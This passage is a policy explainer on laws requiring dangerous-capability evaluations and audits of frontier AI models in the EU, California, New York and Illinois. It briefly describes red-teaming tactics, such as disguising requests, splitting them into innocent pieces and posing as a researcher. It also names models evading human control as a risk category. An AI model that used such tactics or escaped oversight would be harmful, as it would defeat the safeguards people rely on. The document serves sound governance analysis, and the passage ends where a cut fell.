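# Mandatory evaluations and independent audits of frontier AI models

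## How a training-compute threshold leads to a duty to test

Mandatory evaluation laws require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. In some places, developers must also let an outsider check their conduct. The European Union created these duties with its AI Act of 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws. Regulators cannot know in advance which models are dangerous, so all of these laws start from the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure.

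### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts gradually as the model processes text. The text comes in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication.

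For ordinary large language models two quantities are enough for an estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

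Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and well below the American threshold of 10^26. The same model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For one common chip, Nvidia's H100, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes half of that in practice. At that rate, the example above would take 16,000 chips about 53 days. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company ran, and for how long, can therefore make a crude check of the company's compute claim.

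The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count safety tests or failed experiments. It also need not count the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. This exemption matters because a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability and a far smaller compute figure. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement.

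### Two thresholds and a revenue test

Under Article 51 of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, July 2026), the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act classifies such a model as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model with systemic risk and places heavier duties on its provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or foreseeing that it will, and may contest the classification with evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the data set, and the model's input and output types.

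The American state laws set the compute threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the serious duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Developers above the compute threshold with less revenue have lighter duties, chiefly a basic transparency report for each model. New York's overhauled RAISE Act and the Illinois law of July 2026 use the same two figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

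No federal statute imposes a similar duty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would also use the 10^26 threshold. The bill's sponsors were still rewriting it in late November 2026.

The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, which was the California legislature's stated aim. It also lets a young company with a lot of investment but little revenue train a very powerful model without taking on those duties. The EU's classification has no revenue test.

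### Why lawmakers count compute

The case for regulating by training compute is mostly practical, since compute is only an indirect measure of risks such as bioweapons. The Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, and instead chose a figure that combines model size and quantity of data and that providers can estimate fairly easily. SB 53 is more explicit about what a good definition needs. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether a developer can tell before training starts if the law will cover it, whether the determination is simple, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. A capability test fails the first criterion because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

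Compute is a poor measure of danger, though, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters used about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters used about 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on far more text. Nobody can tell from these figures which model is better at chemistry. Capabilities also depend on the quality of the data and the skill of the training team, which the formula leaves out. A weather-forecasting model can use more compute than a capable chatbot and be of no help to a terrorist.

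A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time in both directions. Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with smaller budgets, so capable models can fall below the threshold. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, unremarkable models exceed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, which the Commission had not committed to. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) does list a review of the threshold among the Commission's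 priorities for the year. Only a handful of models exceed the American threshold of 10^26 so far, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The threshold can still work as a first filter despite these problems, because it only determines which developers must test their models, not whether those models are dangerous. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to run unnecessary tests. It is worse if a dangerous model is below it, because nobody then has a duty to test the model, and the Commission's power to designate it helps only if somebody has noticed the danger.

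### From the threshold to the duty

Crossing the training-compute threshold creates a direct duty to test in the EU and an indirect one in California. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to perform model evaluations, including adversarial testing. California requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under that framework and of their results. Its duty to test therefore depends on a document it wrote itself. New York's law follows a similar pattern, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit.

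### Evaluation, adversarial testing, audit and certification

People use these words loosely. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) warns that such terms risk losing their meaning when writers treat them as interchangeable. The activities differ most clearly in what they examine and what they produce.

| Activity | Object of the examination | Criterion | Output |
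|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What the model can do | A level of ability, such as an expert's, or a danger threshold fixed beforehand | A score or an estimate of ability |
| Adversarial testing | How the model and its safeguards behave under deliberate attack | The behaviour that the safeguards ought to prevent | A record of the attacks that worked, and how hard they were |
| Compliance audit | The company's conduct and records | The law and the company's own framework | A written opinion on whether the company complied |
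| Certification | A product or an organisation | A published standard with a pass mark | A certificate on which others may rely |

Suppose the worry is that a model could help an amateur to grow a dangerous virus. In a capability evaluation, testers might give the model laboratory problems that normally need a trained virologist and compare its answers with those of virologists. The model's manners are beside the point here; the testers want to know what it can do. (The wider term, model evaluation, also takes in tests of what a model tends to do and of how well its safeguards hold.)

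In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers assume that the model has the knowledge and try to get it out by disguising the request, splitting it into innocent pieces or posing as a vaccine researcher. Bogen points out that the term covers two rather different exercises. A search for unforeseen harms needs a broad group of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while a test of one particular safeguard may work better with specialists and a fixed protocol. A company that runs one and reports it as the other gives the public less information than it appears to. A failure to break the safeguard also does not prove much by itself, since the next attacker may have more time or a better idea.

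A compliance auditor may never use the model. If the company's framework includes a promise to run a virology test before every release, the auditor looks for evidence that the company ran the test and that the right people saw the result before they approved the release. If both happened, the auditor gives a favourable opinion, even if the test was a bad one, provided that the company promised nothing better. A company with a harmless model can also fail its audit because it skipped a step.

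Certification goes furthest, because others are meant to rely on the certificate without repeating the work. That requires a settled standard, and there is none for frontier models. The AI Act's chapter on high-risk AI systems provides for certificates, but its chapter on general-purpose models does not. SB 53 creates no certification scheme for frontier models either.

### Who does the testing

How much weight a test result deserves depends partly on who runs the test. In first-party assessment, the developer's own staff test the model. They know it best and have the fullest access to it, but they work for a company that wants to sell it. In second-party assessment, the developer hires a contractor, who brings an outside view and may have rare expertise, but who works to the developer's instructions. In third-party assessment, the tester is independent of the developer and has no stake in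 the result.

An assessor can be paid by the developer and still be independent. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Illinois law requires an independent third party, which the developer retains. Bogen's questions are a more useful test of independence than payment: does the developer control which systems the assessor may examine, which questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are made public? If the developer controls all three, the assessor is effectively a contractor. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their approach to third-party assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but not to commission an audit. External evaluation is also still immature. The Commission said in 2025 that its enforcement would take into account that the field was developing and its methods might at first be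 inconsistent.

The state can also test models itself and, unlike everyone else, does not need the developer's invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

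### A duty without a named test

All these laws make assessment compulsory but leave open which tests to run. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the AI Act as relatively vague on how providers should carry out their duties. The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document, fills in much of the detail. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess and several kinds of assessment method, but each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 does not specify any tests or a pass mark.

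The main reason not to write specific tests into law is that tests become outdated within months. A set of problems that separates strong models from weak ones in spring may be too easy by autumn, when every new model gets nearly all of them right. Legislatures don't amend statutes that quickly, so developers would have to keep running a legally required test long after it no longer separated strong models from weak ones.

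The main danger is that a developer can meet the duty with weak tests, since a model will usually look harmless if testers don't try hard to draw out its dangerous capabilities. CSET cited a 2025 finding that fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Even the reported tests appeared to lack validity.

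## Annual audits in American state law

An outside audit can catch a developer that skips its safety tests or misreports the results. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have proposed mandatory annual audits since 2024, but only Illinois has enacted them. The Illinois clause repeats much of the wording of a California bill that never became law, but omits several of that bill's stronger provisions.

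### SB 1047, the bill that failed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. From January 2026, it would have required their developers to hire a third-party auditor every year to check compliance with the bill's main section. That section required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a model, including a procedure for testing with "reasonable care" whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers could not release a model that posed such a risk.

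An auditor working to that standard would have had to judge both whether the company ran the tests and whether the tests were reasonable. The bill made this easier by requiring developers to write the protocol precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether they had followed it, and to record their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

Under the bill, California's Government Operations Agency would also have issued binding rules for audits by January 2027 and revised them every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly could have faced civil penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations. Oddly, the first audits would have been due a year before the rules were due.

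Each developer would have published a redacted copy of the audit report and sent the same copy to the state Attorney General, who could have demanded the full version. For violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that imminently threatened public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

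Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press's tracker of AI legislation. In his veto message, he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objections concerned the bill's scope and did not single out the audits. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but does not require audits.

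### Two laws without an audit

When California wrote SB 53, its own AI policy working group had already recommended third-party audits in its final report, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The legislature instead required companies only to disclose outside evaluators' involvement, and a company that used none can comply by saying so. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

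New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement, though some secondary sources list one. The bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState. After the legislature passed an amended version in June 2025, eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* still included third-party audits among the bill's requirements. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes an annual review by the developer itself.

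In early 2026 the New York legislature repealed the entire article it had passed the previous summer and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which does not require developers to commission an audit. Large developers must describe in detail how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose the extent of those evaluators' involvement. Confusion about the requirement persists, perhaps because the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* mentions the use of third parties among the practices that developers' plans must describe, which a quick reader could mistake for a duty to hire one.

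Governor Kathy Hochul was responsible for most of the rewriting. She opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and legislators then bargained for some stronger provisions to be restored, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' opposing wish for stronger rules. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the replacement on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

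Some New York legislators have since tried to restore an outside check. *S. 10373*, a 2026 State Senate bill, would require large developers to give their unredacted documents to a "third party verifier" and forbid payment that depends on the verifier's findings.

### How Illinois passed its law

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Illinois bill was a placeholder that sat almost untouched for over a year, until Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Republicans in both chambers co-sponsored it. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had earlier introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also provided for third-party audits.

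Governor JB Pritzker almost certainly signed the Illinois bill on 6 July, because the Daily Herald reported that he signed it on a Monday, and 6 July was a Monday. Levi and colleagues also give that date, as does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a frontier AI framework starts on 1 January 2028. The audit duty starts on that day too, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The signing date has no legal effect on the audit. Short summaries tend to leave out the 90 days, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) does.

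### What the Illinois auditor examines

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit, which only large frontier developers need, as a check on compliance with the whole Act, but the text is narrower. The auditor examines compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10. That section contains the duties to:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year
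- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model
- send the state regular summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework

The required audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents or the protection of whistleblowers, because these are in Sections 15 and 20. A company could hide a serious incident from the state and still receive a favourable opinion, unless its framework included a promise to report such incidents. In that case, the auditor could treat the failure to report as a breach of the framework.

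The framework need only address catastrophic risk, so an auditor has no duty to look into problems such as biased hiring tools or leaked customer data. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

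The auditor must produce a signed report stating whether the company "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations, with the company's reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, and disclose the audit's methods, the people who worked on it and their conflicts of interest.

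### Standards, independence and access

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, the first half of this phrase has an established meaning: the rules that professional bodies publish on how to plan an audit, how much evidence to collect and how to word the opinion. Those rules can help an AI auditor sample records or interview staff, but they don't cover how many attempts a model should get at a virology problem. The Illinois General Assembly did not define the phrase for AI or assign an agency to do so, which is the largest difference from SB 1047.

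To keep the audit independent, neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company chooses its auditor and may pay it, but may not make any payment depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. But the company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly give auditors a right to use the model.

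### The published report and the penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions. State officials may request access to the report, but even then the company may keep its redactions. This is a real loss compared with SB 1047, because the audit clause gives officials no right to see the redacted text, even if they suspect that it contains the important findings. The Act does exempt unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected that officials might obtain one some other way.

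A company that fails to have an audit done, publish a required document or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to misleading statements and unreported incidents. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum first penalty is less than one day's revenue. Auditors face no penalty. Only the Attorney General can sue. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but it may provide evidence of one.

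| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Auditor's criterion | Reasonable care, and the developer's protocol | – | – | Section 10, including the developer's framework |
| Source of audit rules | State agency and board | – | – | "Generally accepted auditing standards" |
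| Attorney General's right to the unredacted report | Yes, on request | – | – | No |
| Maximum penalty for the developer | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Penalty for the auditor | Yes | – | – | None |

### One audit year

Suppose an imaginary company, Tarn, has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2027. Because the Act uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, Tarn becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Its first audit year might go as follows.

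| 2028 | Event | What determines the timing |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tarn publishes its frontier AI framework. | The Act |
| February | Tarn invites bids from auditors and rejects one that owns Tarn shares. | Tarn |
| March | The audit duty begins on 31 March, 90 days after Tarn qualified. Tarn hires an auditor for a fixed fee. | The Act |
| April | Tarn sends the state its first summary of internal-use risks. | The Act, or a schedule agreed with the state |
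| May | Tarn releases a new model and publishes its transparency report on the same day. | The release |
| June | The auditors start reading unredacted documents at Tarn's offices. | The contract |
| July | On 3 July Tarn makes a material change to its framework. | Tarn |
| August | Tarn publishes the change and its reasons on 20 August, 18 days after the legal deadline. | The Act allows 30 days |
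| September | The auditors compare test logs and release approvals with the framework, and interview the executive responsible. | The contract |
| October | The auditors ask Tarn to explain the late publication and record its answer. | The contract |
| November | Tarn receives the signed report on 10 November. | The contract |
| December | By 10 December Tarn publishes the summary and the redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state. | The Act |

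The auditors might call the August delay a material deviation, or they might decide that 18 days is too short to count. If they report it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

The table also shows that the law sets little of the schedule. Tarn must retain an auditor every year and publish within 30 days of receiving the report, but the Act has no deadline for finishing the audit and does not define the period it covers. A slow audit can therefore delay publication without any obvious breach. Even on this fairly brisk schedule, the public learns the result seven months after the model came out. The audit does not hold up a release, so it can influence one only if the company expects somebody to look at the records later.

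### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Suppose Tarn's only biological test is a quiz of 40 multiple-choice questions about virology. The framework allows the model one attempt at each question, without tools and with its refusal training switched on. Tarn treats the model as dangerous only if it gets 90% right. The model refuses most of the questions and scores 20%. A committee reads the result and approves the release, as the framework requires.

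The auditor can confirm that Tarn ran the test, that the score was below the threshold and that the right people signed. The auditor would be correct to conclude that Tarn substantially complied, and Tarn's internal controls may deserve praise. But nobody has found out whether the model could help someone make a virus, because a model that refuses to answer questions can score low even if it could answer them correctly.

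A determined auditor has a few ways to say more. The framework has to deal with ten topics, among them the company's approach to capability thresholds, mitigations and the use of third parties, and leaving one out would be a breach. But the Act only requires a description of how the company "approaches" each topic, and a thin description will usually do. (New York's law requires companies to describe how they handle the same topics "in detail".)

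The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor more grounds to object. If Tarn claims in its transparency report that the model cannot help with biological weapons, the auditor could call the claim misleading, since the quiz cannot support it. Tarn would reply that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which is a defence under the Act. If Tarn reported only the score and the threshold, the auditor would have much less to object to.

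The auditor may also criticize the quiz, because the Act's list of contents is a minimum. But the auditor is not required to do so and has a reason not to, since Tarn decides whom to hire next year. Under SB 1047, the same quiz would have been a compliance problem, because a developer using it could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care to detect the danger.

The Illinois law can therefore penalise a company for promising more demanding tests. A competitor that promises twelve difficult tests and completes eleven may have a material deviation on its public record, while Tarn has none. A cautious company lawyer would advise promising less. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this incentive, because outside experts can compare them and say which company tests more seriously, unless too much is redacted.

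### The arguments for and against

Supporters of audits usually argue that self-assessment is not credible. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* on the blog AnIntent, which took the remark from another website. He is right about the present arrangement, but the Illinois law only partly changes it. The company still chooses the tests, and the auditor checks that the company ran them. This catches a company that lies about its tests or quietly drops them when a release is late.

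In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Edly-Allen argued for putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe rather than after one. Pritzker focused more on federal inaction, saying at the signing that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but that many of them were captive to special interests.

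Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the Illinois bill. A company in their position has practical reasons to accept an audit. It already publishes a framework, so the extra cost is modest, and the law puts the same burden on rivals that do less. It also gains from similar rules across states, and Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a de facto national standard. The Illinois law also allows a company to comply by following a federal regime designated by the state. That regime must require independent audits at least roughly equivalent to those in Illinois, so a federal law based on disclosure alone would not qualify.

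Opponents' main objections concern cost and delay. In 2025 a coalition wrote to New York legislators opposing the audits then in the RAISE bill. It argued in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* that annual audits and compulsory testing would slow innovation and create a barrier to entry, especially for new developers. Neither objection has much force against the Illinois version, because the revenue test exempts most start-ups and a developer can release a model while its audit is still under way.

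A more serious objection is that auditors have no agreed standards to audit against. The Illinois General Assembly did not define auditing standards or set up a certification for auditors. A competent outsider can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised and published its documents on time. The lack of standards would be a much bigger problem for an audit of whether those tests were any good, but Illinois did not require that kind of audit.

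## The European duty to evaluate to the state of the art

Illinois auditors check whether a company followed its own plan, but the EU's AI Act requires the tests themselves to reflect the "state of the art". A company that follows its plan could therefore still break European law if its tests are poor. The Act does not describe a good test, and most of the detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice.

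### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). This includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

Under this wording, the provider has to keep records, so even thorough red-teaming does not satisfy the duty if it was not documented. Because the purpose is to find risks, a provider would also struggle to defend a test that could not have found any.

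"Standardised protocols" and "the state of the art" can conflict. Agreeing on a standard protocol takes time, and the best new method may be a month old and known to only one laboratory. Article 55 does not rank the two. A sensible reading is that providers should write down their procedures, apply them consistently, and update them as methods improve.

Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, release or use, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*. The testing clause does not mention outside evaluators, though Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes independent external testing as an option where appropriate. The explicit duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice.

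### Who decides what is state of the art

The phrase "state of the art" ties a legal duty to the best current methods. EU data protection law, for example, uses it for security measures. As better methods appear, the duty in Article 55 becomes more demanding without any amendment to the text. Tarn, the imaginary company from the Illinois example, might have defended its virology quiz when everybody tested models that way. Once other testers routinely remove a model's refusals and give it tools, relying on the same quiz breaches the duty.

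The drawback is uncertainty, because a provider cannot look up the required test and competent experts may disagree about whether a newer method is better.

The provider is the first to judge whether its evaluations are state of the art. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines "best practice" as the methods that providers themselves accept as the best at a given time. "State of the art" is a higher standard, defined as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. The difference matters if the whole industry tests badly. For example, if every company gives its model one attempt at each problem, and academic researchers then show that ten attempts reveal far more ability, a single attempt may still be best practice but is no longer state of the art.

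The Code lets a provider use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, if a model cannot write a working program, its provider probably does not need an elaborate simulation of a hospital network to show that the model is bad at hacking. Providers may also use their own method if they can show that it is at least as good. In either case, they must keep a justification for their choice and show it to the AI Office on request.

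The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can then disagree. It gets advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, so judges may have to decide whether a biology test was good enough.

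Harmonised standards carry more legal weight than the Code. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and under Article 55(2) a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with its duties as far as the standard covers them. The Commission's original request for AI standards, in 2023, concerned high-risk AI systems, so standards for evaluating general-purpose models need separate work. The Commission can also give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law. In 2025 it took the lighter step of confirming, together with the member states, that the Code was an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance, according to EU Reporter (2025).

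### How the Code of Practice fills the gap

Independent experts wrote the Code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

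Before releasing a model, a signatory works out how it could cause serious harm, tests it, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
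- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For each risk, the signatory must run evaluations that are at least state of the art and meet the Code's criteria for scientific rigour. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour they did not expect. The lighter, often automated tests that a company runs during development need not meet the same criteria.

The signatory can release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as a test that failed to bring out the model's full ability. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them. So the signatory must meet the state of the art in looking for risks, but has considerable freedom over how much risk to accept.

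### What signing gains, and what happens without it

According to EU Reporter, signatories that follow the Code get a reduced burden and more legal certainty. They can explain their conduct by pointing to a text that the Commission has already called adequate. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The Code states, however, that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could find that a signatory followed the Code and still broke the law. This would be most likely where the Code uses a flexible word such as "appropriate" and the company chose the least demanding interpretation.

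A provider that does not sign the Code, such as Meta, which announced its refusal in July 2025, has the same duty under Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with the Code's. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

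A non-signatory that used only its own staff to test a model's cyberattack ability would have to explain why the AI Office should trust the results as much as an outsider's. To support its case, it might separate the testers from the product team and give the AI Office everything needed to repeat the tests. The Commission might not accept this argument, which a signatory that hired a qualified outsider would not have to make.

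Providers must bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance by 2 August 2027. Newer models have no grace period.

### The duty to use external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a cybersecurity firm's tests do not meet it for biological weapons unless the firm also has biologists who know how to evaluate models.

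An evaluator is qualified if it has significant expertise in the risk, has experience testing models, keeps information secure and agrees to protect any confidential material it needs. It must also be independent of the signatory. The AI Office has held a workshop on these conditions, which it describes in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The signatory must give evaluators adequate access, information and time.

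After release, the signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish its criteria for selecting them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Their evaluations come too late to stop a launch, but may find problems that a few weeks of testing before release missed.

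The Commission describes the duty more broadly than Article 55 does. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act itself requires providers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This broader reading makes little difference for signatories but could matter a lot for other providers.

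A reasonable argument supports her reading. If leading developers routinely let outsiders test their models, external testing may have become part of the state of the art, in which case a company that skips it falls short. A non-signatory could reply that Article 55 applies the phrase to protocols and tools, and that a good protocol is just as good when an employee runs it. But employees have a reason to stop searching once they get a convenient result, which weakens this reply. Still, if lawmakers had wanted to make external testing compulsory, they could have written it into the article.

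### The exemption for a "similarly safe" model

A signatory may skip external evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The Code sets these conditions:

1. The reference model either came onto the market before the Code's publication or has completed the full risk assessment. In the latter case, the signatory must have judged the risk acceptable and the AI Office must have received the Model Report.
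2. The signatory knows the reference model well enough to compare the two. The Code presumes this for the signatory's own models, and for others only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A rival's closed model will rarely qualify.
3. Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.
4. The signatory does not foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
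5. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must themselves be state of the art. The signatory may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
6. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other grounds to expect an increase.

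The signatory must allow a safety margin for what it does not know about the reference model and for measurement error. It must also explain in the Model Report how it met the conditions.

Some real releases show how demanding these conditions are. The examples apply the Code to what the companies said publicly about their models. They do not describe claims the companies made to the AI Office.

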